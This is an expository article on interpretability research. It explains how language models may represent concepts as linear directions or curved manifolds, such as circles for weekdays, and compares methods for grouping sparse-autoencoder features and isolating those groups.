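# Linear subspaces and curved manifolds in language-model activations: how groups of sparse features are tested

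## Directions, subspaces and curved shapes in a model's activations

Researchers use linear subspaces and manifolds, two kinds of geometric object, to describe how a language model stores a concept. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. A list of $d$ numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and several thousand in larger ones) can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. Anything the model represents about the text at that layer, such as the fact that the current word is a weekday, must affect the point's position.

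For many concepts, a single direction in this space seems to be enough. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Days of the week are the standard example of a concept that seems to need more. Several related directions respond to them. These directions may make up one flat region, the activations may trace a curve inside that region, or the directions may belong to separate concepts that resemble each other.

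### One direction for each feature

The view that single directions suffice is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the version from which most later work starts. They call a representation linear if every model feature (a property of the text that the model itself represents) has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum,

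$$x(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\, w_i ,$$

where $t$ is the text, the vector $w_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and the number $f_i(t)$ is the strength with which that feature is present. Only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. The strengths themselves can depend on the text in as complicated a way as one likes.

Part of the support for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Such analogies don't always work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the well-known GloVe word vectors got 75% of them right on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Another argument is that most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which can read a feature off its direction with a dot product. Use of the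 phrase "linear representation hypothesis" has grown quickly, from two new papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025 by the survey's count.

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model with 768-dimensional activations surely represents more than 768 things. Elhage and colleagues proposed that models represent more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. The features' directions are then only nearly perpendicular, so one strongly active feature looks like slight activity in several others. A model can tolerate this interference if each feature is absent most of the time.

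"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, in a small network that compresses a list of features $z$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wz$, and then reconstructs them as $z' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions and features that were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. These directions formed regular arrangements, first opposite pairs and then other symmetrical figures. This makes it harder to tell what produced a regular polygon found in a model, since this kind of overlap can produce one.

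### Sparse autoencoders

If activations really are sums of rarely active directions, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i a_i(x)\, u_i , \qquad a_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b) + b_e\big)_i .$$

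Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activation, $W_e$ is a learned matrix, and $b$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Each unit of the SAE is a sparse feature with an activation strength $a_i(x)$ and a decoder vector $u_i$, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. Training lowers the squared error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i a_i(x)$, and the penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 sparse features.

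Sparse features are different from model features. Because an SAE has only one-dimensional units, it describes whatever the model contains as a sum of single directions, even where the model has no such directions. Bricken and colleagues saw a possible example of this. Their smallest dictionary had one sparse feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits; the next had three, and the one after that had many more. The decoder vectors of these related features lay at small angles to one another. Bricken and colleagues allowed for two explanations. The larger dictionaries may have been picking up finer distinctions that the model really makes; one of the three base64 features, for instance, responded to strings that encode ordinary text, which nobody had been looking for. Or they may have been dividing one continuous structure into smaller and smaller pieces.

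Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since found that the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a basis as SAE features. So a learned dictionary is only one possible starting point for finding related groups of directions, though most searches have begun with one.

### Seven weekdays in a plane

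The span of a group of decoder vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. It is always a subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. Seven decoder vectors span at most seven dimensions, and fewer if some of them are weighted sums of the others. We can't tell from the span alone which of its points the model uses.

An idealised week makes the difference concrete. Number the days from Monday, $k = 0$, to Sunday, $k = 6$, and give each the point

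$$p_k = \left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

These points are the corners of a regular heptagon on a circle of radius 1. We can place them in a model's activation space using a matrix $V$ with $d$ rows and two perpendicular columns of length 1. The activation for day $k$ is $V p_k$, so the seven activations lie in a plane inside a space of hundreds of dimensions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) will find that plane. It subtracts the average from a cloud of points, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on. The directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (x_k - \bar x)(x_k - \bar x)^\top$, and the variances are its eigenvalues. For the seven days, the average is zero, the squared cosines and the squared sines each sum to $7/2$, and the cross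 terms cancel. PCA therefore returns two variances of $1/2$ and zeros for the rest.

So the linear dimension of the week, meaning the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it, is 2. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to move along the shape, is 1, because the angle alone fixes the position on the circle. (Seven isolated points have no length to move along, so strictly the 1 belongs to the circle drawn through them. Whether a model makes any use of the rest of that circle is something to find out by experiment.)

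The two variances of $1/2$ show that the points lie in a plane, but not that they form a circle. A filled-in disc of points with the right spread would give the same two variances. If the model instead gave each weekday its own direction, with all seven at right angles and of length 1, PCA would return six equal variances of $1/7$, because the points would span six dimensions rather than two.

The point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies in the plane because it is an average of two points in the plane. But its distance from the centre is $\cos(3\pi/7)$, about 0.22, so it is far inside the circle. The week therefore has both a subspace, which is the plane, and a manifold, which is the circle that the activations occupy within that plane. Asking which of the two it has is a badly posed question.

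A curved shape often lies in a subspace with more dimensions than in this example. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tracks the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variance. As the count increases, the average activation moves along a curve through these six dimensions. They describe this representation in four ways, as ten sparse features, a subspace, a curve in that subspace and a set of 150 linear classifiers, and use whichever description suits the task.

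Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. The word has a stricter definition in mathematics, and nobody has shown that activations satisfy it. They call the looser usage partly convention and partly hope.

### Circles in small networks, then in language models

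The first circles of this kind were found in networks trained only on arithmetic. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained small models on modular addition, in which the total returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, as on a clock. Their simplest model learns a vector for each input number and adds the two vectors, and a further network turns the result into an answer. When the model began to get unseen sums right, the vectors had formed a circle.

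The seven-day example shows why a circle helps. Days 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do days 1 and 2. The midpoints of the two pairs lie in the same direction from the centre, at distances of 0.22 and 0.90, so a network that uses the direction of the midpoint can give the same answer for both. The inputs lie on the circle and their midpoints lie inside it, so such a model uses parts of the plane that no single input occupies.

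Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole algorithm in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number as sines and cosines at five main frequencies, then combines them using the standard identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, which amounts to adding by rotating around a circle. Each frequency has two directions, so the final step reads the answer from about ten directions. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the circles were the mechanism and not a by-product, though only in a network trained on a single task that practically requires them.

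Researchers studying language models were meanwhile speculating about something similar. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) pointed to an older finding in image models, where around ten neurons each respond to curves in one range of orientations and together cover the full circle of orientations. In a toy problem with features spaced evenly around a circle, Chris Olah and Josh Batson saw hints of the same split into discrete pieces, though they called the results extremely preliminary. A few months later, Bricken and colleagues took up the idea of "feature manifolds". They noted that several correlated features might together form one manifold, and that some manifolds would have no unique description as a finite list of directions, which might explain why their features kept splitting.

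Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested the guess by searching for such shapes. They grouped the decoder vectors of SAEs, kept only one group's contribution to each activation, and examined the result with PCA. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in order. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the days and the months did. The days formed clusters at the corners of a heptagon with no points between them, much as in the idealised week.

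The finding led researchers to clarify some terms. Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that every feature lies along one line and the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They disputed only the first. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated the two. He also admitted that *Toy Models of Superposition* had promised an appendix on multi-dimensional features that never appeared.

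### The additive picture with room for shapes

Keeping the sum and dropping the restriction to lines gives the formula that Engels and colleagues propose:

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t) .$$

The formula looks almost the same as before, but $f_i(t)$ is now a short list of $k_i$ numbers, and $V_i$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $k_i$ columns that places the list in activation space. When a feature is absent, its term is zero. The subspaces of different features must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of any unit vector from one and any unit vector from another stays below some small bound. If every $k_i$ equals 1, the formula reduces to the old one. Engels and colleagues also require that no $f_i$ splits into simpler parts, a condition they call irreducibility, so that the sum doesn't bundle unrelated things into one term.

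For the weekdays, one could write $f(t) = r(t)\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where the angle $\theta$ gives the day and $r(t)$ gives the strength with which the model represents any day. As $r$ varies, the circle sweeps out a disc, which has the same dimension as the plane containing it. In the groups Engels and colleagues studied, the first principal component was a direction of overall intensity, and the circle widened along it. The shape was therefore closer to a cone, which has linear dimension 3 and intrinsic dimension 2. Any quoted dimension depends on whether strength is included. Gurnee and colleagues leave it out when they call their character-count curve one-dimensional.

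Bhalla and colleagues distinguish each manifold, which has a few intrinsic coordinates, from the flat space of $k_i$ dimensions that contains it. An activation is the sum of one point from each active manifold. The ordinary linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. Superposition begins when the $k_i$ sum to more than $d$, the dimension of the activation space, so the number of dimensions a manifold uses is $k_i$ rather than its number of intrinsic coordinates. Representing the days of the week on a circle takes two dimensions, while giving each day its own perpendicular direction takes seven. They adopt this picture to have something exact to reason about, and do not claim that real networks obey it.

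### Four hypotheses about a group

If an SAE produces several sparse features that all respond to weekdays, the model may have several one-dimensional features that happen to be similar, rather than one multi-dimensional feature. Bricken and colleagues suspected that decoder vectors cluster mainly because their features have similar effects: two features that raise the probability of similar next tokens will push the activation in similar directions.

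Seven separate features for the days of the week could also form a heptagon, since the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed unrelated features into symmetrical figures. The calendar order is better evidence against separate features. Seven labels can go round a circle in 360 different ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, so packing alone would rarely produce that order. But separate features could still end up in order if neighbouring days have the most similar effects. Olah suggested looking at the gaps between days. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that supports one continuous feature. He also thought it plausible that any multi-dimensional feature can be rewritten as a collection of one-dimensional ones, in which case the choice is partly about which description is more natural.

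The group might instead fill a flat subspace with no further structure, such as a plane in which every point is a possible state. Latitude and longitude could form such a plane. Engels and colleagues use this pair as an example of a feature that splits into two, because the coordinates can vary independently. The same holds for any bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, given suitable axes. By their criterion, a structureless plane counts as two ordinary features, so this hypothesis differs little from the previous one.

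Activations can also lie on a curved shape inside a small subspace. Most of the subspace is then empty, and a straight path from the activations for Monday to those for Thursday leaves the region that ordinary text produces. Bhalla and colleagues report a range of such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, including shapes for ages, temperatures, days and colours. The colours lie on a bowl-like surface with hue running around it. To find these shapes, they wrote sentences in which one quantity varies and little else does, which makes a clean curve easier to find than in everyday text.

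All three accounts assume that the representation is a sum of separable parts. That assumption may be false, which Olah regards as by far the most damaging possibility because it would reopen basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights. The nearest known case comes from a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Róbert Csordás and colleagues, whose 2024 result Lee and colleagues list among the counterexamples, found that such networks can store token positions in concentric layers, like an onion. Position in this scheme depends on a vector's size rather than its direction, so no position has its own subspace to isolate. Elhage and colleagues expected such representations to be inefficient and therefore rare, though this is an intuition rather than a theorem. An SAE alone cannot test the assumption, because it writes every activation as a sum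 whether or not the model does.

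## Choosing which sparse features belong together

The SAE that Engels and colleagues used on one layer of GPT-2 small has about 25,000 sparse features, and the few that respond to weekdays are not labeled as a group. Researchers look for such groups by checking which way the features' decoder vectors point and when the features fire (have an activation strength above zero). The two methods can suggest different groups. Which one to trust depends on how the SAE has divided up the concept, and theory only partly predicts that.

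### Why a circle might get many decoder vectors

Engels and colleagues grouped sparse features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions. They argued that two decoder vectors can span the plane of a two-dimensional irreducible model feature, but both sparse features must then fire on nearly every input where the model feature is present. (If one were usually off, the model feature would consist of parts that don't occur together, so it wouldn't be irreducible.) The sparsity penalty raises the loss when both fire. An SAE with enough sparse features can reach a lower loss by using many decoder vectors, each pointing at a different part of the shape, so that one or two of them can reconstruct any given point. Neighbouring vectors then point in similar directions, so a search for similar directions should find them.

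For a circle, we can work out the saving. Space $n$ decoder vectors of length 1 evenly around a circle of radius 1, and rebuild each point exactly from the vectors on either side of it. The sum of the two strengths, averaged over the circle, is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n} .$$

With four vectors, one for each end of two axes, the strengths needed to reconstruct a point on a unit circle sum to 1.27 on average. The average falls to 1.05 with eight evenly spaced vectors and to 1.006 with 24. A penalty proportional to the summed strengths therefore favours extra vectors, though the benefit soon becomes tiny.

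Small experiments by Engels and colleagues support this. When they trained an SAE with two sparse features on points from a circle, both fired on every point. With ten sparse features, the decoder vectors spread out around the circle and only some of the features fired on each point. They then placed two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 sparse features. Nearly all the sparse features in use lined up with one of the two planes, and clustering them by angle recovered both planes.

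Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, have since formalized this argument as theorems. If only one decoder vector can be active at a time, the number needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension of the model feature. For example, reconstructing every point of a unit circle to within 0.1 takes 32 vectors, and a sphere in three dimensions takes about 400 or more. If *d* vectors can be active at once, where *d* is the feature's dimension, then *d* vectors are enough. They also prove that a dictionary containing exactly the right basis is unstable under the usual penalty on summed strengths, because a continuous path leads from it towards the crowded solution and reaches a strictly lower loss. They propose building dictionaries from subspaces instead of single vectors.

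### Where the argument breaks down

The counts above are for points at a fixed distance from the centre, but real weekday activations also vary in intensity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped improving at about $2d$ sparse features for a $d$-dimensional shape, probably one for each end of each axis, so these SAEs did not cover the shape with many vectors.

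The encoder is a likely reason. A ReLU unit fires on one side of a flat boundary, which can cut off an arbitrarily short arc of a circle of fixed radius. But a line that cuts off a short arc at distance 2 from the origin misses every point at distance 0.5, so a single unit can't respond to a narrow range of angles at every intensity. The crowded dictionary may still be better in principle, but the encoder may be too simple to use it. SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest units on each input (TopK SAEs) might avoid this problem because their units compete, but these experiments covered only ReLU units and a variant with a learned threshold.

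A search by direction would split up the group it was meant to find, because the four vectors at the ends of two axes have cosine similarities of 0 or −1.

The evidence from real SAEs is mixed. Michaud and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In layer 12 of the 2B model, decoder vectors had closer neighbours than random vectors would, but few had a neighbour that was almost parallel. Some of the SAEs had 10 to 100 features whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the one SAE they checked, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of over 250 million tokens.

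### How many sparse features a manifold can absorb

The same researchers asked what would happen to very large SAEs if covering a manifold did keep paying off. They treat the SAE as a budget of $N$ sparse features to divide among the model features. Each sparse feature serves only one model feature, and different model features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the losses add:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

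Here $p_i$ is the frequency of model feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of sparse features that represent it, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss when it occurs. A one-dimensional model feature that is either on or off needs one sparse feature, and a second brings no benefit. If every model feature were like this, the best SAE would have one sparse feature for each of the $N$ most common model features.

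Now suppose that the loss on each model feature falls gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$, and that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, one more sparse feature must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

When $\alpha < \beta$, the number of model features found grows in proportion to $N$. When $\beta < \alpha$, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the SAE's sparse features, however large $N$ is, and the number of model features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. A single manifold is enough to cause this. In a simulation where the most common model feature was a manifold with small $\beta$ and all others were either on or off, an SAE with 100 million sparse features found only 3 million model features.

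The model gives good reason to worry that manifolds could fill up SAEs, but whether this happens in any real SAE is an open question. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta$ at about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem. For shapes with varying intensity, which they consider more realistic, the loss levels off so early that the problem disappears. The value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how firing frequencies fall with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs (slopes of −0.57 and −0.74). But if frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, those slopes would seem to make $\alpha$ negative, which would rule out the problem.

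### Grouping by direction

The simplest way to group decoder vectors is to build a graph in which each vector is a node and two nodes are linked if their cosine similarity is at least a threshold $T$. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. The groups are the graph's connected components, meaning the sets of nodes that can be reached from one another along links.

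In the idealised week, the decoder vectors point at the corners of a regular heptagon, so neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart −0.22, and days three apart −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 links only neighbouring days, but those seven links form a ring, so the week stays in one group. A threshold of 0.7 would split it into seven separate days. Real weekday vectors probably share an "any weekday" direction, which would raise all these similarities. The method's reliance on chains of links is also a weakness, because a single stray vector between two groups can merge them.

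For Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues used a lighter version of this procedure on an SAE with 65,536 sparse features, trained on layer 8:

1. Link each decoder vector to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.
2. Treat every link as running both ways.
3. Delete links with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
4. Take the connected components as groups.

The clustering gave about 2,700 groups with between 2 and 1,000 members. The researchers looked through roughly 2,000 of them and, apart from the days and the months, found none that was obviously irreducible. The number of neighbours hardly affected whether the weekday group appeared, but the threshold did. Everything merged if the threshold was too low, and every sparse feature ended up in its own group if it was too high, but there was a reasonably wide range in between.

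GPT-2 small's roughly 25,000 layer 7 features were few enough for spectral clustering, which starts from the full matrix $S$ of similarities between features, here based on the angle between their decoder vectors. In its standard form, the method computes $L = D - S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues vary little between very similar features, so using them as coordinates places those features close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm then divides the features into a number of groups fixed in advance, here 1,000. Every feature is assigned to a group, whether or not it belongs with the others, and the groups average about 25 features each. The researchers found their three calendar circles by inspecting about half of the groups.

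Cutting the graph at a threshold doesn't always make the spans of different groups nearly perpendicular, although Engels and colleagues say it does so by construction. Suppose a group contains two decoder vectors 10° apart. The plane they span contains a direction at 90° to one and 80° to the other. A decoder vector pointing that way has cosine similarities of 0 and 0.17 with the group's members, so a threshold of 0.5 puts it in another group, even though it lies in the first group's span. A group's span can therefore include directions unrelated to the concept.

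### Grouping by firing

The other approach ignores direction and counts how often sparse features fire on the same tokens. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which the two sparse features fire. The team that found the weekday circles tried this measure too, and it turned up nothing as interesting as cosine similarity had. Even so, Engels and colleagues expect a large improvement from using whichever of the two similarities is higher for each pair.

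Jaccard similarity might fail to group features that belong together, such as those for the days of the week. A token can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday", so a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature that each respond only to their own day have a Jaccard similarity of zero. Yet they belong to the same circle because they are active on different tokens.

Grouping sparse features by how often they fire together works in some cases. In 2024 Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom built Jaccard graphs for SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and raised the threshold until the largest connected component had at most 200 members. Most sparse features ended up alone, but the remaining groups included months and days of the week. In one weekday group from GPT-2's layer 0, one sparse feature detects the day and another detects whether the token contains a space, so the two fire on the same token. A group in Gemma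 contained features for "one of", "some of" and "all of", and the phrase "many of" activated a mixture of the "some of" and "all of" features. Clarke and colleagues also compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 sparse features. The groups became smaller and fewer as the SAEs grew, as one would expect if narrow features that fire on different tokens replace broad ones that overlap.

The choice of measure may hardly matter for decoder vectors that are close together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes and found that cosine similarity predicted similarity of activation well when it was above 0.5 ($R^2$ of 0.87). *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) also reports that sparse features with similar directions tend to fire together, though less clearly in layer 0 than in layer 12. Pairs with low cosine similarity are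 harder, and they make up 14 of the 21 pairs of days even in the idealised week.

The more recent *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one sparse feature fired reduces uncertainty about another. It divides this by $\sqrt{H_g H_h}$, where $H_g$ and $H_h$ are the two features' uncertainties (entropies), keeps the top 1% of pairs, and runs Leiden community detection, which finds sets of nodes with more links inside than out. It then drops sets with fewer than four members, leaving 814 groups. Mutual information can also detect features that fire together less often than chance, but this signal is very faint for rare features. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 10,000, they should coincide about once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together is weak evidence that they exclude each other.

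### Capture, shattering and dilution

How the SAE divides the manifold determines whether the sparse features in a group fire together or at different points. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. In compact capture, a small fixed set of decoder vectors spans the flat space that contains the manifold, and the same sparse features fire at every point. In shattering, each sparse feature covers its own patch, with little overlap, so a longer curve needs more of them. In dilution, which is between the two, several sparse features fire at each point, the set changes gradually along the manifold, and the total number of features is far larger than the manifold's linear dimension.

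They tested the distinction on artificial data with 48 known manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They placed these at random angles in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by summing one point from each of four manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 sparse features and $k$ from 3 to 25. To measure capture, they kept only the few decoder vectors that best explained each manifold and checked how much of the manifold the SAE still reconstructed.

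The manifolds shattered at low $k$, were captured compactly by the SAE at intermediate $k$, and became diluted at high $k$. Capture peaked near $k = 4$, which is surprisingly low because four of these manifolds together need about ten dimensions on average. All 48 need only about 126, so they would almost fit in the space without sharing dimensions. Real activations are surely more crowded, and an SAE could do worse on them for that reason alone.

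SAEs did do worse on Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on the layer where they had found curved shapes, and repeated the measurement on those shapes. The explained variance kept rising well past each manifold's linear dimension before levelling off, which is dilution. On the manifold for calendar years, most SAEs learned some sparse features that respond to the final digit, and so fire once a decade, and others that indicate the decade. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, its own account of the work, the interpretability company Goodfire gives an example from the temperature manifold, where a sparse feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and one for extreme heat fires at the other.

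The definition of capture is strict because it allows only two sparse features for a circle. Feature strengths can't be negative, so without an offset a circle needs at least three features, and the arrangement that Michaud's team inferred needs four. A plateau "well beyond" the linear dimension probably still means dilution, but a group twice the expected size doesn't necessarily.

### Ising couplings

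To find groups in all three cases, one needs a measure that counts both firing together and taking turns. Bhalla and colleagues borrow one from physics, where the Ising model describes magnets whose atoms each point up or down. Let $s_i = +1$ if sparse feature $i$ fires on a token and $-1$ if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability $p(s)$ whose logarithm is

$$\log p(s) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j - \log Z ,$$

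where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ for the direct relation between $i$ and $j$. From the formula, the log-odds that feature $i$ fires, given all the others, are $2\big(h_i + \sum_j J_{ij} s_j\big)$. Switching feature $j$ on therefore changes them by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7, a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same amount, and a coupling of zero means that the two are independent once we know what all the other features are doing. Plain correlation lacks this last property, because a third feature can make two others look related.

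Couplings within a group should be positive if the manifold is captured compactly, negative if it is shattered, and mixed if it is diluted. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that features belong together, so in the artificial benchmark the procedure fits the couplings and runs a community detection algorithm on their absolute values. It then uses PCA to check each resulting group for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components. The groups were cleanest for $k$ between about 8 and 16.

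Dilution is the hardest case, because mixed signs and overlapping subsets blur the boundaries between groups. Real SAEs seem to fall into this case. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training unreliable, but the best option until better dictionaries exist.

### Why the two studies disagree

The same study compared five measures: cosine similarity, conditional co-activation (the probability that one sparse feature fires given that another does), correlation of activation strengths, pointwise mutual information and Ising couplings. For colours, days and temperature, the researchers took the top three sparse features from a supervised selection and checked whether each measure was high for features of the same concept and low for features of different concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation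 of activation strengths failed to separate them.

That seems to contradict the earlier success with cosine similarity, but the comparison covers only nine sparse features, which make 36 pairs, nine of them within a concept. The way the features were selected may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the study, Bhalla and colleagues choose sparse features one at a time, each for the variance that the previous ones left unexplained. If they chose these nine in the same way, they favoured features whose decoder vectors point in different directions, and cosine similarity was likely to fail at grouping them.

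The contradiction over firing is also smaller than it looks, because Jaccard similarity and conditional co-activation treat unequal features differently. Suppose one sparse feature fires on every weekday and another only on Mondays, with all days equally common. Their Jaccard similarity is 1/7. But the general feature always fires when the Monday feature does, so the conditional probability in that direction is 1. (It is also 1 for a feature that fires on every token in the language, so such features need removing first.)

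One SAE may cover a weekday circle with closely spaced vectors, which makes the circle easy to find by comparing feature directions, while another may spread the same circle across features that point in many directions and activate on the same tokens.

| Measure | Compact capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Can be near 0 | High between neighbours if patches are small | Varies |
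| Jaccard similarity | High | Near 0 | High only within a region |
| Ising coupling | Positive | Negative | Mixed |

Searching for unknown groups among tens of thousands of sparse features is also a different task from telling three known groups apart, and both approaches have had some success at it. Cosine similarity found weekdays in two models without anyone specifying them. The Ising procedure, applied to an SAE with 32,768 sparse features, recovered temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a manifold for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. A fair comparison would run both searches on the same SAE and count how many known concepts each recovers, which neither study did.

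### Which method to use

If the concept is known in advance, there is little reason to cluster. It is easier to write prompts that vary the concept, record the activations, and pick the sparse features that explain most of the variation.

For an open-ended search, the nearest-neighbour cosine graph is the starting point that takes the least computation, because it needs the decoder vectors but no text. One can build it at several thresholds and keep the groups that persist. It will miss compactly captured manifolds and anything the SAE stores as opposite directions, so it makes sense to add links from firing data. Conditional co-activation is a good choice for sparse features of unequal breadth. Counting over whole passages instead of single tokens can link features that fire on different tokens, since a text that mentions Monday often mentions Tuesday, but it will also link features that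 share only a topic.

Ising couplings are most useful when there is reason to expect shattering and enough text to detect it. Fitting them takes a lot of computation because 32,768 sparse features make about 537 million pairs. Fitting only a shortlist takes less, but then the couplings don't account for the influence of features left off the list.

Repeating the search on a second SAE trained on the same layer is useful whatever the method. The individual features in the group will probably differ, but the shape should be similar. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, they found weak agreement between decoder directions but strong agreement in how the SAEs laid out points on a given manifold. A doubtful feature is usually worth keeping at this stage, because one can always drop it later and look again, whereas a missing Wednesday feature leaves a gap in the days-of-the-week circle that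 is easy to mistake for a property of the model.

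## Isolating a group by removing every other feature

An activation on the word "Monday" reflects the day, but also the sentence's grammar, its topic and whatever the model is computing about the next token. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, which may have nothing to do with the day. Engels and colleagues had this problem when looking for the answers to date sums in Mistral 7B. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", the layer 25 activations on the final token already contain the answer, but Engels and colleagues found no circle in the leading principal components. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the activation from the starting day and the number of days, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each possible value, and subtracted the prediction. The top two principal components of the remainder formed a very clear circle of answer days.

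The subtraction leaves such a circle intact because neither the starting day nor the duration alone predicts an answer's position on it. The 49 prompts combine every starting day with every duration from one to seven. For any fixed duration, each day of the week is the answer exactly once, so the positions on the circle average to zero. The same is true for any fixed starting day.

Regression requires a label for everything it is used to remove, which is possible for 49 similar prompts but not for ordinary text. Using a group of sparse features avoids the need for labels.

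### Keeping only the group's part of the sum

An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum, so one can simply leave out terms. For a group $S$, the group reconstruction is

$$r_S(x) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i(x)\, u_i ,$$

with the same strengths and decoder vectors as in the full sum. The procedure of Engels and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run the whole SAE encoder on activations from a large sample of text.
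2. Set the strength of every sparse feature outside the group to zero.
3. Drop every token on which no member of the group fires.
4. Add up the remaining terms for each token and run PCA on the resulting vectors.

The order of the first two steps matters for a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest feature activations. Removing the other features before this selection would activate group members that otherwise fall outside the top k.

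Step 3 is there because the group reconstruction is exactly zero on most text. Suppose the group fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, where its reconstructions have mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$. If we kept the other tokens, the covariance of the whole set would be

$$p\,C + p(1-p)\,\mu\mu^\top .$$

The second term adds variance along the direction from the origin to the group's average. The first principal component would then tend to separate weekdays from everything else, which we could already do.

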